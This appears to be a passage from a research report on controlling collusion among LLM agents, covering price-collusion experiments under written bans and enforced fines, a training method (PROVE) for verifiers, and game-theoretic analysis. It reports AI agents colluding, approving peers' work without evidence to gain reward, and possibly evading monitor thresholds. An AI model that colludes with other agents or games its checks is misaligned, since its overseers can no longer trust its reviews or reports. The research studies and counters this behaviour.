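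Each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. There were three pairs running on one model and three mixed pairs, and each pair played 15 times under each of three sets of rules:

- **Ungoverned.** The firms maximized profit without any rule against collusion.
- **Constitutional.** The prompt included a written ban on collusion, but nobody enforced it.
- **Institutional.** A program looked for signs of market division in the public data. It issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behavior.

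The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialization and market concentration exceeded their levels in the one-round equilibrium.

| Rules | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Constitutional | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Institutional | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The average rating was lowest under the institutional rules for all six pairs. When GPT-5 Mini played against itself, it colluded more under the written ban, and the rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The models seldom colluded severely under the institutional rules, though an auditor who saw only the ungoverned runs might have inferred that they had a strong tendency to collude.

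The fines follow a simple condition for deterrence, which is that the chance of a sanction multiplied by its expected cost must be at least the extra profit from colluding. For example, if colluding earns an extra 200 per round and leads to a sanction 40 percent of the time, the sanction must cost at least 500. But a rule that meets this condition on average may still leave more than one equilibrium, and the first step in this scheme was a warning that cost nothing.

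The program took action in 81 of the 90 institutional runs and issued 427 fines, almost five per run. Fines should have been rare if the penalties were an effective deterrent and the firms fully understood the rules and responded only to profit. The penalties therefore seem to have deterred the firms only partly, or only after the firms had been fined.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the program monitored specialization and concentration, the same measures that determined the collusion rating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could have learned to stay below the program's thresholds while still restricting competition. Total profit was 16 percent lower than in the ungoverned runs, but the fines may account for part of that decline.

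The firms also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover. In Cahyono's experiment, GPT-6-Luna stopped most of its collusion only when an audit message named the violation, even though the penalty was the same without that message. The notices may have had a similar effect. Testing the same notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the payoffs.

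### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

In the verification task described earlier, the rewards already predicted nearly a single outcome, but it was the wrong one, because agents received a higher reward for accepting a peer's work without the complete log. Luo and colleagues' training method, PROVE, leaves the reward that agents see in the task unchanged. It replaces only the signal that updates the model during training with one that depends on the evidence behind each verdict.

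| Situation | Training reward for accepting | Training reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is one point better without the log, regardless of what the peer does or how often its work is correct. When logs are available, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting without evidence, so an agent can't get the best result by rejecting everything.

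Luo and colleagues also analyze a more obvious solution, which is to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty *λ* (lambda) for accepting faulty work. If the peer's work is correct with probability *p*, rejecting without the log is better only if

*λ* > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The penalty must exceed about 11 points at the 87 percent success rate in these experiments, 36 points at 95 percent, and 196 points at 99 percent. A penalty based on outcomes therefore has to grow as the agents become more competent, while the evidence-based reward works at any success rate.

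The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They credited each step with the result it affected, so a private reflection received the reward for the agent's next verdict. On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, this training reduced mutual approval from 65.0 to 1.0 percent of episodes, the drop mentioned earlier. When each agent's verdicts are counted separately, acceptance without the log fell to 5.5 percent.

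When the channel was large enough for the logs, the trained model accepted about 92 percent of the work for which it had received a complete log, the same as before training, so it had not simply learned to reject. When the rule was reworded, the untrained model colluded in 52 percent of episodes and the trained model in none.

Training only the reviewing steps risked making agents worse at their own tasks, so the researchers also rewarded agents for solving those tasks correctly. After four updates, agents with this additional reward solved 86.7 percent of their own tasks, compared with 80.8 percent without it, and colluded less.

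PROVE makes rejection without evidence the best choice in training, but accepting still earns more in the task itself. The trained agents therefore don't behave as one would predict from the task's incentives alone. An auditor who knew only the task's reward might suspect that the agents had a goal of their own, when they had learned a disposition from a different reward.

The method needs a rule that a program can check reliably. Luo and colleagues' program looked for a nearly exact copy of the log and sometimes missed one in another format. When logs could get through, 36 percent of the trained model's acceptances that the program counted as unverified followed a complete log it had failed to recognize. All the results come from one type of task, and the researchers say the method does not cover rules whose evidence requires judgment.

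### Unlisted payoffs, joint deviations and learning

A scheme has a single equilibrium only for the payoffs the designer considered. Suppose worker A privately values leniency at half a point. With a guarantee of 3.1, A prefers to be lenient if its peer is, because leniency is then worth 3.5 to A, so mutual leniency is an equilibrium again. With a guarantee of 4, A is strict unless the private value exceeds 1 point. The larger guarantee secures good reviews from more kinds of worker, but it also hides small private values that a smaller guarantee might reveal.

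The way agents earn a reward may also affect their choices. When researchers rewarded agents for acceptance itself in the verification task, Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped accepting, although accepting was the dominant choice if only points mattered.

Workers might also deviate together. In the collusive-looking version of the review game, mutual leniency gives each worker 5 points. Guaranteeing A 5.1 points makes mutual strictness the only equilibrium of a single round, but each worker then gets only 4, so both would still do better by being lenient together. If they meet repeatedly and return to strictness after any breach, they can sustain leniency when *δ* is at least about 0.09, because A gains only 0.1 points by switching to strictness and then loses 1 point in every later round.

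The 10-point penalty in Cahyono's experiment had the same weakness. Before any penalty, each acceptance adds an expected 14.8 points to the two agents' combined score, so only a penalty above 14.8 points would rule out acceptance in every equilibrium, no matter how patient the agents were. A penalty that large might still not have changed their behavior, since DeepSeek's agents kept accepting after the reward had stopped, even when paired with a partner that always rejected.

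Whether workers reach the single equilibrium also depends on how they learn. If they know their payoffs and respond to what their peer did last time, a lenient pair in the original review game reaches it two rounds after the organization introduces the guarantee. A becomes strict in the first round, and B follows in the second.

Workers that learn only from their own scores may take much longer, because they can't discover the guarantee until they try being strict with a lenient peer. Suppose scores vary randomly from release to release with a standard deviation of 1 point. A worker would need about 800 releases with each type of review to detect a 0.1-point advantage with reasonable confidence, but only about 8 to detect a 1-point advantage. A guarantee of 4 therefore makes the right choice much easier to learn, though the organization has to award it for every release that A checks strictly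 before B follows.
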